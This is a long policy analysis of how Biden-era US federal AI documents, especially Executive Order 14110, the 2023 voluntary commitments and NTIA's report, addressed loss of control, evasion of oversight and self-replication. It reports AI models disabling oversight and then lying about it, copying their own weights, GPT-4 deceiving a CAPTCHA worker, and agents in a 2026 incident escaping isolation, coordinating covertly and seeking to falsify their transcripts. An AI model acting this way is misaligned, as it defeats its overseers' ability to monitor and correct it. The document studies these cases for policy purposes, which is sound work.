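# Loss of control in Biden-era US federal AI policy documents

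## What does loss of control mean, and which federal documents could have addressed it?

Loss of control is a situation in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily regain that control. The administration of President Joe Biden mentioned this danger in several documents between July 2023 and January 2025: a set of promises from AI companies, an executive order, rules for federal agencies, technical guidance and a national security memorandum. These mentions were a few short phrases, while the provisions on weapons, cyberattack, discrimination and privacy were far longer. The significance of the phrases depends on what they described, the legal force of the documents, and whether they appeared among the aims, the definitions or the instructions.

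### Definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If an AI agent deletes the wrong files, its operator can still switch it off. The report treats that sort of failure separately, as a reliability problem.

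Other definitions set different thresholds. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in the month the Biden administration ended, uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" and does not mention cost. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loosest definition, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The paper acknowledges that this wording includes an AI that is merely unpredictable and has no goal of its own.

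This section's opening definition falls between these. It requires an escape from control that is somewhat difficult, but not necessarily impossible, to reverse. A looser definition would include every clause on reliability, while a stricter one would exclude nearly everything federal drafters wrote, because they wrote about abilities that might lead to loss of control and hardly ever about loss of control itself.

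Loss of control can also be active or passive. In the active kind, an AI system behaves in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. In the passive kind, people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because competitors are doing the same. Federal rules touched on the passive kind under the term "automation bias", meaning over-reliance on a system's output. Most of the Biden-era wording concerns the active kind.

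When the Biden-era documents were drafted, experts saw loss of control as a future risk. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) records broad agreement that known general-purpose systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, because their capabilities were too limited. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of the relevant capabilities, but still below the level that would make loss of control possible. They also found that experts disagreed widely about its likelihood. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

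### Four things that the documents run together

In one set of laboratory experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. This behavior involves two abilities. Oversight evasion circumvents or disables monitoring, while deception produces false beliefs in other people. A model can do either without the other, but Executive Order 14110 joined them in a single phrase about evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

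Operators routinely copy models, but a model can also copy itself without authorisation, and shutting down one machine would then leave other copies running. In at least one laboratory study, a model that had the chance copied code and weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) to new servers, after the experimenters had presented the code and weights as its own. But Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that models could not reliably complete key steps outside the laboratory, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing.

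The ability to carry out long tasks unsupervised differs from the others in that customers want it and it does not imply deceit or disobedience. It matters to loss of control because a system could hardly stay out of control for long without being able to plan and act over an extended period. The term "system autonomy", which the 2024 memorandum uses but does not define, seems to fit this ability best, although a reader could stretch it to cover self-replication too.

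When a person misuses a model, nobody has lost control of it, because the model does what its user wants and the fault lies with the user. Bengio and colleagues therefore classify malicious use separately from loss of control, which they consider a malfunction. The two can overlap, since somebody could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control over AI.

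Federal drafters seldom separated misuse from unintended system behaviour. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses "AI safety" to mean reducing harm from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior". The definition of red-teaming (structured testing for flaws) in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) also covers both undesirable system behaviour and the risks of misuse. A clause about AI risk in general is therefore weak evidence that its drafters had loss of control in mind.

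The wording is worth rereading after an incident in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of that AI-testing organisation and one from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to communicate and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

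The agents recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks, so the case was not misuse. They also researched ways to falsify the transcripts of their own actions. Whether it was loss of control depends on the definition. Many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, so the case falls far short of a definition that requires control to be impossible to regain. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know of the breach until a week after it happened, and people cannot readily regain control of a system they do not know has escaped.

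### What each kind of document can do

Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control: an AI system must have the necessary capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them against human intentions, and people must deploy it in a setting where it has the access and permissions to do harm. A government can address each condition with different tools. Testing before release mainly concerns capabilities, and rules about where agencies may use AI concern deployment. Propensity is the hardest to assess, because models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and work on it falls largely to researchers.

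An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. Agencies must carry it out within existing law, but it cannot change a statute. Executive Order 14110 did not bind independent regulatory agencies; where the drafters wanted their help, they wrote that these agencies "are encouraged" to act. The order reached private companies only through powers Congress had already granted. The administration relied on the Defense Production Act for reports from developers of the largest models, and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, accordingly classes the order as applying primarily to government.

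Without such a statutory basis, an order does not bind companies. A recent example is Executive Order 14434 of September 2026, in which President Donald Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute, places no obligation on private parties and has no penalty. Orders are also easy to undo, since the next president can simply sign another. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A regulation that an agency has completed under an order is harder to undo, because the agency must normally complete another rulemaking to repeal it.

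A national security memorandum works much the same way inside government, and a later president can rescind or replace it as freely. Biden addressed his to 26 officials, from the Vice President to the Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. It put no duty on AI developers. The safety testing was voluntary, and one central instruction was "subject to private sector cooperation". The memorandum also has a classified annex, which covers adversaries' use of AI among other things, so any claim that the memorandum omits something can hold only for the public text.

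The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issues memoranda on how agencies must operate. Its main AI memorandum in this period, M-24-10, governed agencies' own use of AI, so it affected companies mainly as suppliers. The Biden administration provided for a counterpart framework for AI in national security systems. OMB can replace a memorandum by issuing a new one.

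Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, is not binding by itself, but it gains force when another document refers to it. For example, Executive Order 14110 required the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure owners. White House officials then had to coordinate steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. That process ended when the order was revoked, and companies remained free to follow or ignore the framework.

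A voluntary commitment binds only the companies that make it, mostly through their reputation. They can stop keeping it, although a new president cannot revoke it. Six companies signed a similar accord at the White House in September 2026, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Arnold & Porter expect that such promises can still, over time, shape what legally counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

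None of these five instruments is an act of Congress. A successor administration could therefore undo the government's part in them without a vote.

### Timeline, July 2023 to January 2025

- **21 July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **November 2023:** The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a body within NIST for testing advanced AI.
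- **28 January 2024:** The order's 90-day deadline arrives for the Commerce Department to require reports from developers.
- **28 March 2024:** OMB issues Memorandum M-24-10.
- **26 July 2024:** The order's 270-day deadline arrives for NIST's guidelines on safe development and red-teaming.
- **24 October 2024:** Biden issues the national security memorandum.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110.

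The memorandum came 88 days before the change of administration. Its most concrete instruction on autonomous AI gave AISI 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to pursue tests of at least two frontier models, so the deadline fell under a different president.

### A test for reading the documents

A concern can appear in a policy document at four levels.

1. **A stated objective.** The drafters declare the aim to be policy. In Executive Order 14110 the place to look is section 2, with its eight guiding principles; in the memorandum it is the three objectives, also in section 2.
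2. **Part of a definition or legal trigger.** The concern helps to decide which models or companies a duty covers. A definition alone gives nobody anything to do.
3. **A tasking to test or report.** A named agency must do a named thing, often by a deadline. The verb matters here: "shall" is an instruction, while "shall, as appropriate" leaves the agency a good deal of room.
4. **A subject of research.** An agency must, or may, study the problem or pay others to study it.

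The levels separate the outcomes an administration said it wanted from the topics it only wanted to learn about. They do not rank practical effect, because a tasking with a date and a budget can achieve more than an ambitious objective that no agency has to act on.

Level 1 requires words about human control over AI systems, or about systems escaping it. The order's first principle is that AI "must be safe and secure", and the order calls for testing to help ensure that systems "function as intended". These words could be read as covering loss of control, since a system that has escaped its operators is not functioning as intended. But they apply equally to a hospital program that misreads scans. If such general language were enough, preventing every conceivable AI failure would count as a stated objective of the Biden administration, and the category would be uninformative.

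None of the levels specifies what must happen if someone finds the danger. A binding rule would specify who must act and how. For example, it could require a developer to withhold the model or an agency to disconnect it, or give an official the power to order either. An instruction to report the finding is much weaker. Under the memorandum, if AISI or another agency determined that a model's capabilities could significantly harm public safety, AISI was to communicate that finding to the developer, with any recommendations for reducing the risk. The developer would still decide what to do next.

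## What did Executive Order 14110 mean by evading human control?

Executive Order 14110 mentions evasion of human control in section 3(k), which defines a "dual-use foundation model". The order uses this term for large general-purpose models capable of serious harm, and other sections require developers to report on them and NIST to write testing guidelines for them. Evasion of human control is one of three dangers the definition gives as examples. The order does not specify whether this means a model that escapes its overseers or a person who escapes oversight with a model's help.

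### The conditions in section 3(k)

In the text that the Federal Register published, a model must meet five conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, a way of training in which a model learns from raw data (by predicting the next word, for instance) without people labelling the examples.
- It has at least "tens of billions of parameters", or weights.
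- It applies across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs highly, or "could be easily modified" to perform highly, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

Almost any large language model meets the conditions on data, training and generality. The size condition, at least "tens of billions" of parameters, excludes small models but sets no exact minimum. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had to apply this condition in a report the order required on models whose weights anyone can download. That report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), treats models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the definition. A small model would therefore not have met the definition even if it were very good at deceiving its overseers.

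Only the condition about dangerous tasks therefore separates the worrying large models from the rest. It is about what a model can do, not what it tends to do. A model that could deceive its overseers would qualify even if it never tried, while one that kept trying and failing might not. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control (capability, propensity and a permissive deployment), and the definition covers only capability.

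The words "could be easily modified" widen the definition considerably, and the order sets no limit on the cost, time or skill an easy modification may take. According to NTIA, customising an existing model typically requires far less technical knowledge and computing power than training a new one, and the gap will probably grow. Someone can fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of new data) or merge several models together. A developer could therefore test a model, find nothing alarming, and still have a dual-use foundation model because somebody else could easily add the missing capability.

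It is less clear whether new permissions count as a modification. Section 3(k) applies to AI models, which the order defines as one component of an information system, and it defines "AI system" separately. If an operator gives a model a web browser, a bank account and a week of unsupervised running time, the system has changed a great deal, but the model may have the same weights. The distinction matters little for a chemical recipe, which is dangerous wherever it appears, but a model's ability to evade human control depends heavily on what it has access to.

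The three examples follow the words "such as by":

- **Weapons:** "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Cyberattack:** enabling powerful offensive operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.
- **Evasion:** "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

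The evasion clause is the vaguest of the three. The weapons clause specifies who gains the ability and requires the change to be substantial, and the cyber clause specifies the method and the breadth of targets. The evasion clause also specifies a method, but not who evades control, whose control they evade, or for how long. A model that hid one error from one tester would fit the clause's wording, although the risk would still have to be serious.

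The list is open because "such as" introduces examples. A model able to copy itself onto other machines without permission could qualify even though section 3(k) does not mention self-replication. Deleting the evasion clause would likewise have barely changed the definition's legal scope, since a model whose escape seriously endangered security would still meet the general condition. The clause mainly served to identify evasion as one of the dangers developers and agencies should look for.

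### Why safeguards do not exempt a model

Under the last sentence of Section 3(k), a model meets the definition even if its developer adds technical safeguards that try to stop users from exploiting the dangerous capability. Without this sentence, a company could train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and then declare that the model posed no serious risk. The knowledge would still be in the weights, and someone might get around the refusals.

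NTIA describes several ways to remove or bypass a model's safeguards. An attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its safeguards and then distribute the altered version freely. Users of closed models can "jailbreak" them by finding prompts that produce answers the developer tried to block, and some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an online interface. The agency thought open-weight models had significantly fewer protections overall.

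There is another reason to disregard safeguards against misuse by users when the concern is evasion of human control, though the order does not give it. A filter that blocks dangerous requests does not stop a model from misleading its own developer during testing. If the model is deceptive enough, its good behaviour under test is also weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

### Does the model evade control, or does it help people to?

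On one reading, the clause describes something close to loss of control, where a model acts against its overseers, for example by disguising what it is doing so that they do not stop it. On the other reading, it describes misuse, where people use a model to conceal what they are doing. A trading firm might use it to hide market manipulation from a regulator, or a criminal might have it write malicious code that human reviewers would mistake for harmless.

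The verb "permitting" suggests that the clause is about people misusing a model. It sits beside "lowering" and "enabling", and in the weapons clause the people who benefit are human non-experts. "Evading human control" would have been a shorter and clearer way to describe only a model that escapes. The sentence on safeguards also supports the misuse reading, since it presents users as the ones who take advantage of the unsafe capabilities.

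The argument from the verb "permitting" is weaker than it looks, because grammatically the tasks are what permit evasion. Skill at a task such as deception could permit anyone to evade control, including the model that has the skill.

The word "human" favours the reading in which the AI itself evades control. People who hide from a regulator evade the law, or detection, but nobody would normally say they evade *human* control. Specifying "human" is useful mainly when the thing being controlled is not human. The misuse reading may also cover too much, because any fluent language model can help someone write a misleading letter. Requiring a serious risk would exclude trivial cases, but the evasion clause would still overlap with ordinary fraud, which the order discusses elsewhere.

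The evasion clause does not distinguish danger from an AI system's own behavior from danger from its misuse, though Executive Order 14110 does so elsewhere. Its definition of red-teaming lists "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" separately from risks of misuse, and a passage on consumer protection refers to "mistakes by or misuse of AI".

The order takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from an existing statute, which describes a machine-based system working towards "human-defined objectives". This definition does not rule out evading control, because a model can do so while pursuing a goal that humans gave it. In the experiments where models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, researchers had supplied the goal.

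The text somewhat favors the reading in which the model itself evades control, mostly because of the word "human", but it does not exclude the other reading. It also covers the mixed case in which a person deliberately modifies or instructs a model to escape its overseers. The choice between readings would have mattered most to someone designing a test. A tester can check for misuse by asking the model for help in deceiving a third party, but checking whether the model itself evades control requires giving it a task and a way to cheat, then comparing what it does with what it reports.

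### The order's purpose and principles

Human control over AI would have belonged in sections 1 and 2 if it had been one of the order's aims. In section 1, on the order's purpose, Biden attributed the dangers of AI to "irresponsible use". He listed fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, the displacement and disempowerment of workers, weaker competition, and risks to national security. He added that AI reflects the data behind it and the principles of the people who build and use it. This account attributes harm to human choices and leaves little room for a system that does something nobody chose, except perhaps through its data.

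Section 2 sets out eight principles, which agencies were to follow "as appropriate". They concern:

1. safety and security
2. innovation and competition
3. workers
4. equity and civil rights
5. consumers
6. privacy and civil liberties
7. the government's own use of AI
8. international leadership

The word "control" does not appear in section 1 or 2 of the order. "Oversight" appears once, in the principle on civil rights, as one of several protections against discrimination.

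The safety principle, section 2(a), comes closest to addressing evasion of human control. It calls for action on the "most pressing security risks" of AI systems and names biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Biotechnology and cybersecurity roughly match the weapons and cyber examples in section 3(k), but nothing in the principle matches the evasion example. Its calls for testing before use, monitoring afterwards and resistance to "misuse or dangerous modifications" are too general to do so.

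A defender of the order could still infer an objective from two of its sections. Section 2(a) refers to "other national security dangers" besides those it names, and section 3(k) treats evasion of human control as an example of a serious risk. Together, they seem to make evasion one of the dangers the administration had resolved to address.

This is a fair reading of the order's scope, but it is weak evidence of a stated objective, because the danger appears in a definition and not in the policy statement. The words "most pressing" are also a problem for this reading, because nine months later a federal agency called the danger speculative.

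### How NTIA interpreted the clause

The order asked the Commerce Department for a public consultation and a report to the president on models with widely available weights. The department's NTIA received 332 comments and published the report in July 2024. It copied the definition from section 3(k) into the report's glossary and added a note to the evasion clause.

The note in NTIA's *Glossary* takes the clause to mean that the model itself evades human control. It describes this as an "as-yet speculative risk that AI systems will evade human control" and lists deception, obfuscation and self-replication as possible means, although section 3(k) does not mention self-replication. It also uses the phrase "loss of control". The note is good evidence of how the department responsible for much of the order understood the clause. However, an agency wrote it after the order was issued, and it has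 no binding force, so it cannot settle what the drafters meant.

The note places the danger in the future because harm would probably require capabilities beyond those of any known system, and wider permissions and resources than people were then giving to AI. NTIA cited an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, which reported that agents built on language models had done well in the video game Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for real-life use. Researchers were still trying to get them to do tasks such as booking flights. This part of the note is now badly out of date, because two years later about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

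NTIA also saw a special problem with open weights. People who download a model can remove its "superficial safeguards", give it more permissions than its developer intended and run it in settings the developer never considered. Openness therefore affects both capability and deployment. But NTIA concluded that work on agents was too early for it to discuss the risks meaningfully in more depth.

The chapters on risks and benefits in the report's main text cover public safety, geopolitics, society, competition and uncertainty about the future, but none is devoted to loss of control. When NTIA discusses control in relation to open weights, it usually means a developer's control over users. A company that publishes its weights cannot withdraw them or see what people do with them. The company has lost control in the everyday sense, because it can no longer supervise users, even if the model has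 done nothing unusual.

The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to gather evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. An appendix shows how this might work for one danger, a malicious person using a model to make a weapon. A grid sorts cases by the expertise the person would need, from a specialised doctorate to none, and by the source of the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. Each square contains a suggested response, such as restricting certain models, restricting the materials or doing nothing.

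The appendix has no such grid for evasion of human control. The note provides a starting point by identifying capabilities, permissions and resources as what would have to change, but NTIA did not turn them into indicators that anyone could monitor.

NTIA admitted that waiting for evidence also carries a risk. Proof of a danger might arrive only after a developer had built or released the model that posed it. If the model's weights were already open, the developer could not take them back.

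### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last full week, the administration issued an export regulation that covered advanced AI chips and, for the first time, the weights of some advanced models. The regulation explained the dangers of such models but did not mention evading human control in the passage where one would most expect it.

That passage, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), draws on an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and lists advanced military and intelligence applications, weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, and human rights violations such as mass surveillance. Its wording on weapons and cyberattacks closely resembles section 3(k), including the reference to lowering the barriers "for non-experts", but it has no equivalent of the evasion example. The bureau's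 accompanying press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), likewise describes what "malicious actors" might do with AI and does not mention what AI might do unprompted.

The rule probably omitted the evasion clause because it was an export control. Export controls govern who may receive a chip or a set of weights, so they naturally focus on hostile governments and criminals. The omission does not show that the administration had stopped believing in the danger of uncontrolled AI, but the clause had not become a standard part of how federal agencies described dangerous models.

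The rule also selected models by the computation used to train them, not by their ability to evade human control. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that the bureau treated this computation as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. The controls applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. They exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, and all open-weight models, which NTIA had singled out as complicating the risk of loss of control.

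The rule might have helped indirectly, because it set security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad. Measures that make weights harder to steal could also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of a data centre. The bureau justified the conditions on national security grounds and did not present them as a defence against the model.

Companies had until May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule. That month the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided in May 2026 that this announcement was also a rule, and that the department should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect.

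### From evasion to cyber capability in Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, after revoking Biden's order, President Trump created a new category of dangerous model, the "covered frontier model", in Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The new order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to choose the threshold at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials, and weapons and evasion of human control are not among the criteria.

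Coverage also has fewer consequences than under Biden's order, which used its definition in a reporting requirement. Under Trump's order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an "apparent shift" from AI safety under Biden's order to AI security. In the report, safety includes aligning models with human values, and security includes protecting AI from cyberattack. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly.

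Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an article for the Arms Control Association, lists rogue behaviour by advanced models among the developments that made the administration reconsider its hands-off approach. He means that models got around the guardrails people had set for them. If he is right, it is odd that evasion of human control helped bring about an order that does not test for it. But he gives at least as much attention to other causes, including a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and the skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model at finding flaws in software.

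A cyber test would still catch part of the danger, because a model usually needs hacking skills to break out of a secure computing environment. OpenAI's agents used such skills against Hugging Face about six weeks after Trump signed the order, and a benchmark that measured those skills well would probably flag such a model. It could miss a model with mediocre hacking skills that persuaded its operators to extend its permissions, or that falsified its reports to them, the sort of deception section 3(k) described. Outsiders cannot check how much of this the benchmark covers, because the process is classified.

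The rest of Executive Order 14409 also treats AI as something that people use. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers, including by employing AI agents. That wording fits a criminal who sends an agent to steal data, but it fits the Hugging Face attack poorly because the agents there were acting outside the tasks that OpenAI had given them.

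Trump did use the language of control three days later, in a separate national security memorandum. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That is a more direct demand for human control than anything in the first two sections of Biden's order, but it applies only to those systems.

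## What did AI developers promise and have to report about self-replication?

In July 2023, seven AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that when testing new models they would give attention to whether a model could copy itself. Three months later, section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report the results of any such tests they had run, although section 3(k) of the order does not mention self-replication. Neither the promise nor the reporting requirement obliged a company to hold back a model that could replicate.

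### The July 2023 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments, which appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was to red-team their models, both internally and with outside experts. In designing this testing they would give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as ways in which a system could make weapons easier to develop
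- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- what a system can do when it is connected to tools or other systems, such as operating physical equipment
- "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'"
- harms to society, among them bias and discrimination

The self-replication item is clearer about who acts than the evasion clause in section 3(k). It describes a model making the copies and mentions no human user, whereas the examples for weapons and cyber capabilities describe a system helping someone. But like section 3(k), it covers only what a model can do, not whether the model would do it unasked.

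The document makes self-replication a subject for testing but does not name it among its aims. The commitment's title refers to misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas", and self-replication presumably belongs among the other safety areas. The introduction, which sets out the companies' duty to test their products, mentions only biological, cybersecurity and societal risks.

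The promise also had a narrow scope. It applied only to major public releases of models more powerful than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could have kept releasing models without testing any of them. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which closed most of that gap. Neither version covered models that a company used only internally. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during an internal evaluation, where a promise about public releases offers little protection.

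The commitments did not specify what a company should do if it found that a model could replicate itself. The introduction gives companies a duty to make sure products are safe before release, and the sixth commitment refers to testing a model's "fitness for deployment". But the document does not say which test results would make a model unfit, so each company had to decide for itself.

### The tests of GPT-4

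OpenAI had already published the results of a replication test in March 2023, when it released GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR, ran the test. The White House gave no source for its wording on self-replication, but this test is a likely one because it was recent and well known, and OpenAI was among the first companies to sign.

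To replicate fully on its own, a model would have to obtain money, rent cloud servers and start new copies of itself on them. ARC tested the parts of this process separately, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). One was getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs and that a replicating model would often run into. GPT-4 got a human worker to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

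The famous CAPTCHA story shows less autonomy than it seems to. *AI Finds A Way* points out that ARC's full account reveals heavy human scaffolding around the model. ARC also concluded that GPT-4 lacked the technical understanding and reliability to replicate by itself. It made things up, and its more complex plans often went off course.

OpenAI described GPT-4 as ineffective at autonomous replication, based on ARC's test of early versions of the model. ARC had not fine-tuned these versions for the tasks. Further training might have produced a more capable agent, so the test could not establish the limits of GPT-4's abilities.

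Later in 2023, the same team published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a cluster of abilities: acquiring resources, creating copies of oneself, and adapting to new challenges "in the wild". The team built four agents, three of them on GPT-4, and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The team warned that this result gave little assurance about the next generation of models unless developers also ran tests partway through training.

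### What a replication test measures

The White House's phrase about models making copies of themselves could describe two different tests. METR's tasks cover the practical work of surviving as an independent program. In one, the agent must set up GPT-J, an older open-source model, on a rented server, so it can pass without copying itself. METR said that its framework did not require a model to steal its own weights or escape from its developer.

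*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) uses a more literal test, in which the AI system has to copy itself, including its model's full parameters, to another machine and run there. The copy can then keep running on a local network with no outside connection. The paper contrasts this with one of METR's hardest tasks, in which the agent writes a worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. The worm would steal access keys and call a language model running elsewhere, so it would stop working if the company hosting that model cut it off.

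The 2025 paper reports that some AI systems replicated themselves without human help. Bengio and colleagues judged more cautiously that models could not reliably complete key steps outside the laboratory. Both can be true because copying files to an available computer is much easier than renting a new one under a false identity and paying for it every month.

A company could therefore test for self-replication in good faith and learn about only half of it. OpenAI's later tests resembled METR's. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes giving the model access to an account on Microsoft's Azure cloud and asking it to load and run an open-source language model, along with simplified versions of such tasks. GPT-4o completed some of the steps but scored 0% on the replication and adaptation tasks over 100 trials. OpenAI kept its promise to examine the subject and also published the result.

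### Whether companies kept the promise

Most of the other signatories published less. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded the 15 companies that had signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI the highest at 83% and Apple the lowest at 13%.

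The indicator closest to self-replication asks whether a company's red-teaming covered all the risk areas in the first commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed.

The other 14 companies may still have tested for self-replication. A company that tested for it but skipped another area on the list would have failed the indicator. Wang and colleagues also counted only what companies had disclosed, and they acknowledge that the companies had not promised to disclose most of the information they looked for. Some signatories may have had little to test, because they mostly built products on other companies' models. The safest conclusion is that the public could not confirm that 14 of the 16 companies had done the promised testing.

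A model would have to copy its weights to replicate itself, so the scores for protecting model weights are also relevant. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment. A company may have had strong protections and not disclosed them, since describing a security system in detail can weaken it.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of this uncertainty. The White House created no mechanism to monitor companies' actions or report them to the public. The wording was also vague enough that two of the researchers, scoring independently, at first disagreed on about a quarter of the scores.

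### The reporting requirement in section 4.2

Section 4.2(a)(i) of Executive Order 14110 gave the government a way to obtain some of this information. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to demand information from companies in order to study whether American industry can support the national defence. The text in the Federal Register sets up the requirement in four steps:

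1. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to begin requiring reports.
2. The reports had to come from companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, or "demonstrating an intent" to do so, and had to continue on an ongoing basis.
3. Each company had to report on its training activities, on who held the model weights and how it protected them, and on how its models performed in red-teaming based on NIST's guidance. It also had to describe what it had done to meet safety objectives.
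4. Until NIST produced that guidance, the company had to include the results of any red-teaming it had conducted on four subjects.

The four subjects were the use of biological weapons by non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the ability to affect physical or virtual events through software, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

Most of this list resembles the July commitments, but it omits chemical and radiological risks, bias, and discrimination. Self-replication remained as one of only four subjects on which the government wanted results immediately, which is better evidence of real concern than its inclusion in the longer July list.

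The order did not define "propagation". If the word adds anything to "self-replication", it may cover cases like METR's worm, where a program spreads from machine to machine but the model behind it does not move. The order's wording would then be slightly broader than that of the commitments.

The fourth step covered only testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-replication could report nothing about it and still comply with the order. The order gave companies a small reason to avoid the test, since they would have to report an alarming result to the government.

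The order required developers to report test results to the government but did not require them to run the tests. Companies that had signed the July commitments had already promised to test, though not to report to the government, so a signatory that kept its word would have had results to hand over. A developer that had not signed, such as Elon Musk's xAI, had made no such promise, so neither document obliged it to test.

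The interim list also applied only until NIST issued its guidance. After that, what companies had to report about self-replication would depend on what NIST had written about it.

Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information, including on self-replication, but did not make a model's release depend on any result. It gave no power to delay a release, demand more training or order a company to shut a model down. A company could have reported that its model copied itself to new servers in every trial and then released the model the same week. The government would have known about the result, and officials could have pressed the company to wait or looked for another legal power.

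### Which models the requirement covered

The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models were subject to the requirement. Until then it applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs. Researchers commonly estimate this figure with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

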